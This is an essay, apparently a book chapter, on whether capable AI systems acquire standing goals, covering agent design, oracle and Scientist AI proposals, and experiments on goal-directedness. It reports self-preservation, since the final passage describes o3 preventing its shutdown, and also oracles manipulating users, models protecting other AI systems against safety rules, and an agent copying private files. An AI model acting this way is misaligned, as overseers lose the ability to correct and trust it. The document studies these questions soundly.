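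Training might produce goal-directed behaviour. When developers score a system by the final result, going round in circles wastes time and adds nothing to the score, so training weakens whatever causes it. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems trained this way, but it depends on the developers caring about results, and consistency alone would not have been enough. If the developers had scored each answer separately, regardless of what happened next, training would have exerted much less pressure towards such behaviour.

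So coherence alone doesn't give a system even the weakest grade of goal. If we also assume that the system cares about outcomes, we can infer something about how well its choices will fit together, but not that it has a standing goal. A booking system may charge one passenger to move from a window seat to an aisle seat, then charge another to move the other way. It doesn't lose money on these opposite trades, because each passenger wanted the change and paid for it. The system can act consistently for each customer without preferring either seat itself.

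### Long tasks and the need for steering

A different argument starts from the difficulty of long tasks. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and that one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose the system notices every error and tries that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 times, and the chance of completing the task rises to 99%. The advantage grows with the length of the task:

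| What the system does about errors | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Notices none | 37% | 0.004% |
| Notices half and retries each once | 60% | 0.6% |
| Notices all and retries each once | 99% | 90% |

Real steps aren't independent, and some mistakes can't be undone. But the table shows why developers who want a system to complete long tasks will want it to notice when something has gone wrong. To do that, the system has to compare what happened with what was supposed to happen, so something has to represent the target.

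But the target can be very modest. When one computer sends a file to another over the internet, the software splits it into small packets and resends any that the other computer doesn't acknowledge. This gets the file through an unreliable network, and nobody supposes that the software has ambitions. A system could also match the results in the last row of the table without noticing any errors, if each of its steps succeeded 99.99% of the time on the first attempt.

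Neither alternative works as well when nobody can list the possible errors in advance. A chemist whose reaction produces an unexpected compound may have wasted a week or found something better than she was looking for. To tell which, she has to consider what the whole project is for. The same is true of a system that has to choose its own intermediate steps, since a step can succeed and still lead in the wrong direction. Such work seems to require a representation of the overall aim that lasts at least until the work is finished.

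Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will make it want things. They use "want" to mean that the system keeps steering towards some result and overcomes what stands in its way, and they don't claim that it will have humanlike feelings. They reason that knowing how to repair a database doesn't help much with designing a molecule, but persistence, checking for mistakes and looking for a way round obstacles help with both. If developers reward success on thousands of varied tasks, they will repeatedly strengthen these general habits.

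Joseph Carlsmith similarly argues, according to Bales and colleagues, that goals are so useful for complex work in the real world that systems might come to pursue them through training even if nobody intended it. Eric Drexler replies that building advanced systems without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable, though his proposal depends on how such designs would work.

Even if training does produce determined pursuit of a target, that pursuit may last only as long as the task. A barrister may argue as hard for the prosecution this month as she did for the defence last month. She keeps her skill and professional habits from case to case, but her commitment to winning a particular case ends with it. Similarly, training on thousands of tasks could strengthen a general ability to pursue whatever target the user provides. A system that kept pursuing an old target would often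 fail at the next task and get a lower score.

Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that a disposition to finish tasks is itself a standing goal. Whether it is depends on the form the disposition takes. A system that pursues whichever task it has been given will do nothing when it has none, but a system whose goal is to have as many finished tasks as possible has a reason to look for more of them and to prefer easy ones. Both might behave identically in training, where there is always a task and the developers choose it, in which case the developers couldn't tell from the score which kind of system they had made.

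Tendencies can persist after they stop being useful. Bales and colleagues describe a system that Rohin Shah and others trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so where there were no monsters. This might reflect a lasting goal of having shields or only a habit. It is easier to tell which by experiment than by argument.

The distinction between a task's goal and a standing goal becomes less important as tasks get longer. The aim of an afternoon's programming can end with the afternoon, but an aim of running a company for five years has to last through five years of changing situations, including many that nobody foresaw, so for most practical purposes it is a standing goal. The argument from long tasks is therefore a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour and an aim that lasts as long as the work, but at most a possible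 reason to expect aims that carry over from one piece of work to another.

### World models

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a related theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They consider an agent that can see the complete state of its environment, which has a finite number of possible states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent accepts many different goals, including long sequences of simpler goals, and achieves each almost as often as any agent could. They prove that anyone who can observe how the agent chooses can work out how likely each action is to lead to each result, which is the information they call a world model.

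Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a stiff door opens when somebody pushes it. She gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to push the door 100 times, but one requires the door to open at most 50 times and the other requires it to open more than 50 times. The two goals begin with different moves, so she can see which one the agent has chosen. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. She repeats the test with other numbers in place of 50. If the agent's choice changes at about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time.

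The agent never stated this probability, and it may not have a separate component that stores it. But it couldn't have chosen so well unless the rule that determined its actions contained this information. The researcher's estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also show that no such conclusion follows for an agent competent only at single-step goals.

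The theorem assumes an agent that can achieve many goals and concludes that the agent has a world model. It doesn't show that anything with a world model has goals, and some things with world models have none. Meteorologists' computers, for example, contain a detailed model of how the atmosphere changes but don't try to influence the weather. The theorem also leaves open whether the agent has lasting goals of its own. The researcher in the example supplies every goal, and an agent that forgot each one as soon as she gave it another would satisfy the theorem's assumptions just as well as an agent with a permanent aim.

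A capable predictor may be close to being a capable agent. If a system can foresee the results of its actions, it needs only a target and a way to compare plans to start pursuing that target. Someone would still have to add these, or training would have to produce them.

### The pressure to build agents

People may well build goals into highly capable systems. Tarsney describes an agent roughly as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. He considers it far from obvious that every sufficiently capable system must be an agent. But he thinks people will probably choose to build more and more agents, because machines that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour.

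Developers can already turn a language model into something like an agent. A person gives the surrounding software an objective in ordinary words, and the model makes a plan. The software carries out the plan and returns the results to the model, which revises the plan. Auto-GPT, an early example that Bales and colleagues mention, connected ChatGPT to the internet in this way. The model might have no lasting aims of its own, but the combined system pursues the objective until it finishes or somebody stops it.

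In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that agents will outperform tools commercially, because people are slow and expensive. A tool, in his sense, only provides answers or recommendations and leaves people to decide what to do. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which takes a machine one minute to do and a person ten minutes to approve. The job takes more than 18 hours with the approvals and an hour and 40 minutes without them, so removing the person makes it eleven times faster. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes nearly 17 hours with the approvals and ten minutes without them, so removing the person makes it about a hundred times faster. As machines improve, their owners therefore have more to gain from removing the human steps.

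Genewein and colleagues expect the same thing to happen across the economy. If AI systems make most intellectual work cheap, the tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them will grow.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn and what to compute. An engineer looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 sections can find it in ten tests by testing the middle of the cable, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on. If she had to choose all her tests in advance, she would need to test all 1,023 joints to be sure of finding the break. A system that decides for itself which source to read, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem has a similar advantage. This is a good argument that the most capable systems will steer their own investigations. But the engineer stops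 testing once she has found the break, and a system that investigates well could also stop once it had an answer.

Competition adds to the pressure, as Vinge argued in 1993. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list competition among the factors that worsen other risks, since it encourages companies to release systems before testing them adequately. Bales and colleagues expect governments to compete as well, and suggest that armies might give AI control of drones.

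Some pressures work in the other direction. Bales and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster would be bad for business, which gives even a company that cares only about profit a reason to invest in safety. People can also stay involved long after machines could replace them. Airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, but regulators still require pilots. High-speed share trading, by contrast, would be impossible if a person had to approve each trade, because programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second. So the argument from economic pressure is a prediction about many separate industries, and it is likely to hold soonest where speed matters most and mistakes do little harm.

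Where the argument does hold, the result is goal-directed behaviour. Whether the system also has standing goals depends on the job. Most customers want a system that switches tasks when they ask, and they have no reason to pay for one that prefers its earlier task. But someone who uses a system to defend a computer network or manage a pension fund wants it to have a standing goal, one it keeps for years, through attacks and market crashes, without waiting for new requests.

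## Designs for superhuman systems without goals of their own

Superhuman ability does not require standing goals if somebody can build a superhuman system that has none. Several researchers have described systems that might qualify. In most of their designs, the system works out what is true or what will probably happen, and people decide what to do.

### Solomonoff induction

The purest case is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It is AIXI without the part that chooses actions. It weighs hypotheses about the source of some data in the same way, and its prediction is the weighted average over all of them:

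P(next observation) = Σ w(m) × P(next observation, given m), summed over all hypotheses m

Here w(m) is the current weight of hypothesis m, and the weights add up to 1. For the coin that is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, the biased-coin hypothesis has about 57% of the weight after four heads in a row, so the predicted chance of another head is 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 73%. After ten heads in a row, that chance is about 89%.

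Solomonoff later proved that the method's total error is finite. Suppose the data are a sequence of zeros and ones, and the shortest program for their true source is K bits long. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities then add up, on average, to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence is. If K is 1,000, then on average at most about 35,000 predictions will be off by ten percentage points or more.

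Solomonoff induction calculates its predictions without regard to what they will cause. It has no actions to choose between and puts no value on any outcome, so it has no goal even in the weakest sense. Yet Genewein and colleagues note that no other method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable environments. No computer can run it, however, so it is not a working counterexample to the claim about engineering.

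### Oracles

An oracle is a more practical design. It answers a question, such as whether a bridge will survive a flood, with a statement or a probability and then does nothing until the next question. Whether this is safe depends largely on what its developers optimise. They could optimise the accuracy of each answer separately, total accuracy over many years, or how much users say they like the answers.

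Scoring an oracle by user ratings rewards flattery, and scoring it by long-run accuracy creates a less obvious incentive to control events and manipulate its users. Even an oracle whose only aim is to reduce its future errors has this incentive, because it would make fewer errors if the world became more predictable or its users asked easier questions. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose only actions are pieces of text.

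Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem for oracles even when developers score each answer separately. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic. A published forecast of 5% keeps them calm, and a forecast of 99% makes them panic, so either forecast would be accurate. But the 99% forecast has a lower expected squared error, 0.0099 compared with 0.0475. Training on this score would strengthen whatever led the oracle to forecast the failure, even though nobody gave it a goal involving banks.

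This is a serious objection to training an oracle on events that its own answers have influenced. It is weaker against an oracle that learns only from records made before it existed, because causing a panic could never have improved its score. Once in use, such an oracle might still have two forecasts that would each prove accurate if given, and an accident of its training could determine which one it gave. Its forecast could then cause the bank to fail even though the system had no preference about whether it did.

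### Counterfactual oracles and short horizons

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a partial solution called the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, a machine erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. Developers score the oracle only on those occasions, by comparing the erased answer with what happened. The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the bank example, it should forecast 5%, because depositors who never see a forecast don't panic.

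The method has drawbacks. If the machine erases one answer in a hundred, the developers need about a million questions to get ten thousand scored answers. The oracle also can't account for the effects of its own advice. If it forecasts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road, the forecast will be wrong, even though the jam would have happened had they not seen it.

Short-horizon, or "myopic", training removes an oracle's incentive to give a worse answer today to get easier questions tomorrow, because developers score each answer immediately and by itself. Genewein and colleagues think that such systems could in principle avoid seeking resources or trying to preserve themselves, at least to some degree. But an answer can still affect the event it is about, as in the bank example, and short horizons make it harder to learn from results that take years to appear. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues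 suggested in 2025 that an overseer could judge how useful each step is likely to be later and include that judgement in the immediate score. The system would then depend on the overseer's foresight, which would limit it on tasks that require planning further ahead than people can.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal is the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, an ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and affect the world only by answering questions. They count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that sorts photographs into their most likely categories has no such preference, but it acquires one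 if its designer gives one category double weight.

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about what causes what. It weights each theory by how short it is and how well it fits the data, much as Solomonoff induction does. The world model also distinguishes what people write from what is true. If a website claims that a pill cures baldness, the data record only that someone made the claim. The author may have made it because the pill works or because they want to sell pills.

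The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. It approximates the average over all the theories, because an exact calculation would take too long. Developers could train it largely on artificial examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on one page but playing well requires a large network. More computing power should bring the network closer to the correct average. The network keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.

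People could use the system to check an agent's proposed actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the system forecasts the consequences. If one theory has 70% of the weight and implies a 1% chance of serious harm, while another has 30% and implies a 60% chance, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 18.7%. Owners who block anything above 5% would reject the patch. If the system had relied only on the more likely theory, it would have reported 1%, and they would have allowed the patch. Bengio and colleagues say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent, and that it needs more research if the agent might hide what it is doing.

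Their solution to self-fulfilling predictions resembles the counterfactual oracle, in that the user asks what would happen if nobody saw the system's answer. This can fail if the premise contradicts everything the system has learned. A conditional probability is the probability of the premise and the outcome together, divided by the probability of the premise, so a premise with zero probability gives zero divided by zero. Any answer then fits the training objective equally well, and the system could give one that serves a hidden purpose. They would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises.

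Goals might also enter the system through its theories. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some hypotheses in a method like Solomonoff's describe worlds that contain intelligent agents, who might have reasons to influence the predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and that ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. This penalty works against a theory with an agenda written into it, but less well against Christiano's example, in which a short program for the laws of a universe produces the agents without extra instructions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more study, though a practical system with limited computing power could hardly simulate whole universes.

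### The 2026 safety proof

In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, produced a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to create a dangerous predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They try to ensure this by restricting training to a fixed set of data and the initial weights of the theories. No update may depend on what happened after somebody used a prediction.

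The finished system would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. For example, an answer that raised the chance of harm from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would multiply the odds by about ten. A dangerous plan would pass this check only if the predictor underestimated the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plan needed thirty independent underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of happening by accident, all thirty would happen together once in 10^30 cases. Training doesn't reward such coordination, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to be extremely rare.

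Errors in a real network are not independent like this, since one internal fault could distort thousands of answers. The theorem doesn't rely on my simple multiplication, but it assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training might produce. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for this assumption but don't measure how rare such predictors are. They also exclude misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

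The proof therefore makes it more plausible that a predictor could stay free of goals as it became more capable. Only building such a predictor can show how capable it would be. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

### Choosing experiments

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system without goals can rank experiments by how much each would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. This is their answer to critics who might doubt that such a system could do good science, because scientists have to decide what to find out. Suppose two theories of a disease have equal weight, so that learning which is right would provide one bit of information. A trial with a 90% chance of success under one theory and 10% under the other has an expected gain of about 0.53 bits.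 If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected gain is only 0.03 bits, and if they are equal, it is zero.

People would then carry out the best experiment and add the result to the data. To avoid calculating the gain for every possible experiment, developers could train another network to estimate it. To train it, they would repeatedly use the system's own model to draw an experiment, a theory and a result that the theory makes likely.

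Ranking experiments is a calculation that ends when the list is complete, and it doesn't require the system to care about the result. However, the formula used for the ranking could also drive an agent. Genewein and colleagues describe "knowledge-seeking" agents, which choose the actions they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Such an agent has a standing goal, unlike a system that gives a laboratory a ranked list.

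Somebody also has to decide which uncertainty matters. An experiment might reveal a lot about the pattern of dust on a laboratory floor, but no scientist would run it. People could make that decision by choosing the questions, but they would then be supplying some of the judgement that the research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. Even if the combined team were superhuman at science, that would not show that the predictor alone was.

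### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes getting broad ability from many limited systems, which he calls services, instead of one general predictor. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, proposing molecules or checking a design for faults. It has bounded time and resources, and it stops once it delivers its result.

Suppose a company wants a new battery. One service searches the literature, another proposes materials, a third simulates them, and a fourth looks for safety problems. Engineers compare the results and order the next round of work. If no service exists for some step, a development service gathers data, trains a new system and tests it. The collection can therefore learn to do almost any task, even if each service does only one. Drexler thinks AI could improve itself in the same way, because designing better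 AI systems can also be divided into limited tasks for separate services.

Some of these services would show goal-directed behaviour. For example, one that looks for a strong, light material has to discard failures and try alternatives. But it does not have to carry that aim into its next job or try to influence which job it gets. The plan for the battery can stay in a document that people approve and revise.

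A project that runs for years with little human involvement is a harder case. Some part of the collection would have to assign tasks, detect when the plan had failed and replace it. If that part kept the same aim throughout, the collection would behave much like an agent with a goal, even if its other parts kept no memory from one day to the next. Drexler can reply that people could divide the project into shorter stages and decide after each one whether to continue. This seems feasible for designing a battery, but less so for defending a computer network against an attacker who acts within seconds. Drexler therefore makes a strong case that broad ability doesn't require a single agent with permanent aims, but he doesn't show that services would match such an agent at every task.

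### Predictors that imitate characters

A language model that has only learned to predict text can produce goal-directed speech without having the goals it describes. If the text so far is a scene in which a prisoner plans to escape, the most likely continuation is more planning. The model produces this planning only by calculating which words are likely to come next. If the next text is a speech by the prison governor, the same model will produce arguments for stronger locks. A lasting goal of the model's own would have to be present in both cases.

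A language model can play a character who has something in mind, although there may be no such thing in the model. Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model may answer a series of questions consistently without having selected any object. If the player asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model can name a different object that fits all the earlier answers.

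Bengio and colleagues likewise say that a model trained only on the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but they warn that the characters it imitates can be. A user's question may lead the model to imitate a person who wants more freedom or would deceive others to get it, and developers can't anticipate every character that users will evoke. If software carries out the character's instructions, the effects are real even if the model itself has no goals. *AI Safety* suggests that imitated human drives may explain why some systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, although doing so doesn't help with any task their users gave them.

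It is less clear whether a system that only imitates people can be superhuman. A perfect predictor asked to continue a beginner's chess game should reproduce the beginner's mistakes. If it is asked for the words of a genius from the year 2500, the most likely continuation is what a present-day novelist would have invented. Bengio and colleagues reply that a model isn't limited to any one person's ability, because it learns from nearly all human writers, can use tools and can run as many copies at once. That could make it superhuman in range and speed. To get better answers than any writer has given, developers usually also train the model with rewards, after which it is no longer a pure predictor. Scientist AI avoids the choice between pure prediction and better answers by estimating whether a statement is true instead of predicting what somebody would write.

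### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could turn any of these predictors into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs it in a loop, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users might do this deliberately or by accident. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties against misuse.

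The loop doesn't give the predictor a goal. If the user replaces the goal in the program with its opposite, the predictor will answer just as well, and if the user deletes the program, the predictor will do nothing until someone asks it a question. So a system can have the knowledge needed to pursue a goal without having a goal. Long, open-ended work may still require the loop, or a person acting in its place.

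### Google DeepMind's judgement

Genewein and colleagues similarly consider it theoretically possible to separate high ability from agency, and conclude that AI may not "strictly require" an agentic design to achieve superhuman performance. They still expect the systems with the greatest impact to be autonomous agents.

Genewein and colleagues misattribute the Scientist AI framework to Lu and colleagues (2024), whose paper describes a different system called The AI Scientist. That system uses language models to come up with research ideas, run experiments and write papers, with the aim of fully automating discovery. It is much closer to the autonomous agents that Bengio wants to avoid. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since Genewein and colleagues also cite Bengio's own work.

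Their cautious wording seems right. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could, and it doesn't steer towards anything in the world, so superhuman ability at a single task clearly doesn't require standing goals. For ability across nearly all intellectual work, the best candidates are an ideal method that no computer can run and several designs that nobody has yet built at full scale. None of the objections shows that these designs must acquire goals of their own as they improve. Someone who believes they must would need to explain why a system that gets better at estimating probabilities from a fixed set of data would start to prefer one outcome to another.

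## What experiments show about goals in current AI systems

A superhuman predictor without goals exists only as a design, but language models that use tools are already deployed. Researchers can test how strongly these models pursue goals and whether more capable models do so more strongly. They need to measure more than success, because a model that fails at a task may have strongly pursued the goal but lacked the ability to achieve it.

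### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In their simplest example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The observer supposes that the mouse is after the cheese, allows for any level of competence, and picks the level that fits best, which here is 80%. The average penalty for the observer's predictions, on the same logarithmic scale that developers use to train language models, is then:

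−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

An observer who gave the two directions equal odds would have an average penalty of 0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that chose at random would score zero.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the cheese explains its movements equally well. Goals that are easier to reach give lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated grid, the best strategy for reaching it scored lower, because getting there was weaker evidence of trying to get there.

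The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If a system's own actions can count as its "goal", any predictable system gets the maximum score, which is the same objection Shah raised to utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing outcomes in the world, and they say it would not be very insightful to score a language model against the text it writes. A low score may mean only that nobody thought of the right goal. The researchers computed the measure only for simple strategies in the toy grid, so for now it is more useful as a definition than as a test of current models.

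### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that separates trying from ability. It compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so the model should measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on measuring alone and used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers should be. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 centimetres.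 If the simulated towers average 17 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by making full use of the ability it has.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed, meaning they did not make full use of their abilities to reach the goal they were given. In a test that involved measuring blocks, every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

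Ability and goal-directedness were not closely related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but they did no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build. The two models that came closest to a full score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also the newest in the test. This may be a trend, but eight models are too few to establish one, and all eight are now old.

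The measure covers only the goal given in the instructions. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that takes too few measurements could be pursuing that background goal rather than lacking goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how animals balance a task against saving energy.

### Whether an objective measure exists

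Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its run fits all three. Adding a second mouse makes goals harder to infer. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. They conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

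They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. A mouse might also search for something yellow without representing it as cheese, in which case part of its goal lies in its surroundings. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

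This experiment is weak evidence about language models. The networks only sorted points into groups, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that a different detecting program might have succeeded. The experiment also examined the networks' fixed numbers, whereas the researchers who found a board inside the Othello network examined its activity while it worked. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that also examines activity. The method uses a model's activity to infer how the model represents its surroundings and what it plans for the next several steps, then checks whether its actions fit both. An agent that walks into a wall may still be pursuing its goal if it has misplaced the wall on its internal map.

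The argument about the cheese is better, but it applies to people too. Nobody can say exactly how specific a shopper's wish for bread is, though removing her usual brand from the shelf and seeing what she does would narrow it down. Experimenters can do the same with a model by changing one feature of the task at a time. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be practical tools, and a score for a stated goal in a stated setting can be used to compare models. It can't be used to determine what a model "really" wants, and a low score for one goal doesn't rule out any other goal.

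### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If capable models had stable goals that differed from their users' goals, one might expect their failures to point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each try four times:

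| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The first model behaves as if it were aiming at 13. The second is aiming at nothing other than 10 and keeps missing.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models usually made at least 30 attempts at each. On every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

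Models also reason for longer on hard questions, so difficulty might have explained the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was substantially less consistent, although about as accurate. Allowing a model more reasoning had a much smaller effect, and made most models slightly more consistent. The inconsistency seems to arise when a model reasons for longer than it usually does on the same question, perhaps because it has lost track of what it was doing.

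Model size had mixed effects on how consistent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

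A larger model can behave less erratically than a smaller one even if variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has 1 and 3. The large model is more accurate and less variable, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 40% for the small model. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left its bias unchanged. An agent that has deleted a file can't average that action with others, but it can often notice a mistake and correct it. Models that now finish many tasks of several hours must be correcting many of their mistakes.

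Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced systems will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. Their measure supports this less than it appears to, because it compares whole attempts. Suppose an agent does its job in nine runs out of ten and in the tenth copies private files, always in the same way. If we score doing the job as 0 and copying the files as 1, the average is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. By this measure, 90% of the error comes from inconsistency, even though the agent may have pursued the files skilfully in every run where it took them. The result is therefore good evidence against one fixed wrong aim that appears in every run, but much weaker evidence against aims that the agent pursues only in some runs.

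The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in a way that mattered for those tasks. Where training has rewarded the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will follow the mistaken reward more reliably.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The more capable a model was, the better a single ranking of the events explained its choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, like those of the money pump's victim. Random choices would make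 25% of triples circular, since two of the eight possible results for each triple are circular.

Larger models tended to value a situation according to the outcomes it was likely to lead to. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their top-ranked option in more than 60% of their answers. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the rankings from the models' internal activity, more accurately for larger models. They infer that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

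The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Hägele and colleagues looked at how errors vary from one attempt to the next, while Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated choices and presented each pair of options in both orders. If a model chooses a parrot over a goldfish 90% of the time when the parrot comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%. That counts as a mild preference for the parrot, although the order affects the answer more than the animals do. A model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. Pooling is a sensible way to remove such effects from a ranking, but they still influence what a model chooses in a single conversation.

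Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values leading models express in surveys change considerably with the format of the questions. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

A model could have a perfectly stable ranking without having a standing goal, just as a film critic can rank five hundred films consistently without trying to get any of them made. The rankings also grew more alike across models from different companies as the models improved, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models were trained on much the same text. A model could have learned from that text which answers fit together, without those answers much affecting what it does when it repairs software.

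Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. This would matter a great deal if it carried over into action, but the researchers note that it does not show current models actively resisting such changes. Testing for that requires giving models an opportunity to resist.

### Resistance to being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models an opportunity to prevent their own shutdown. It set them simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs. Many people took this as evidence that a machine had tried to preserve itself.

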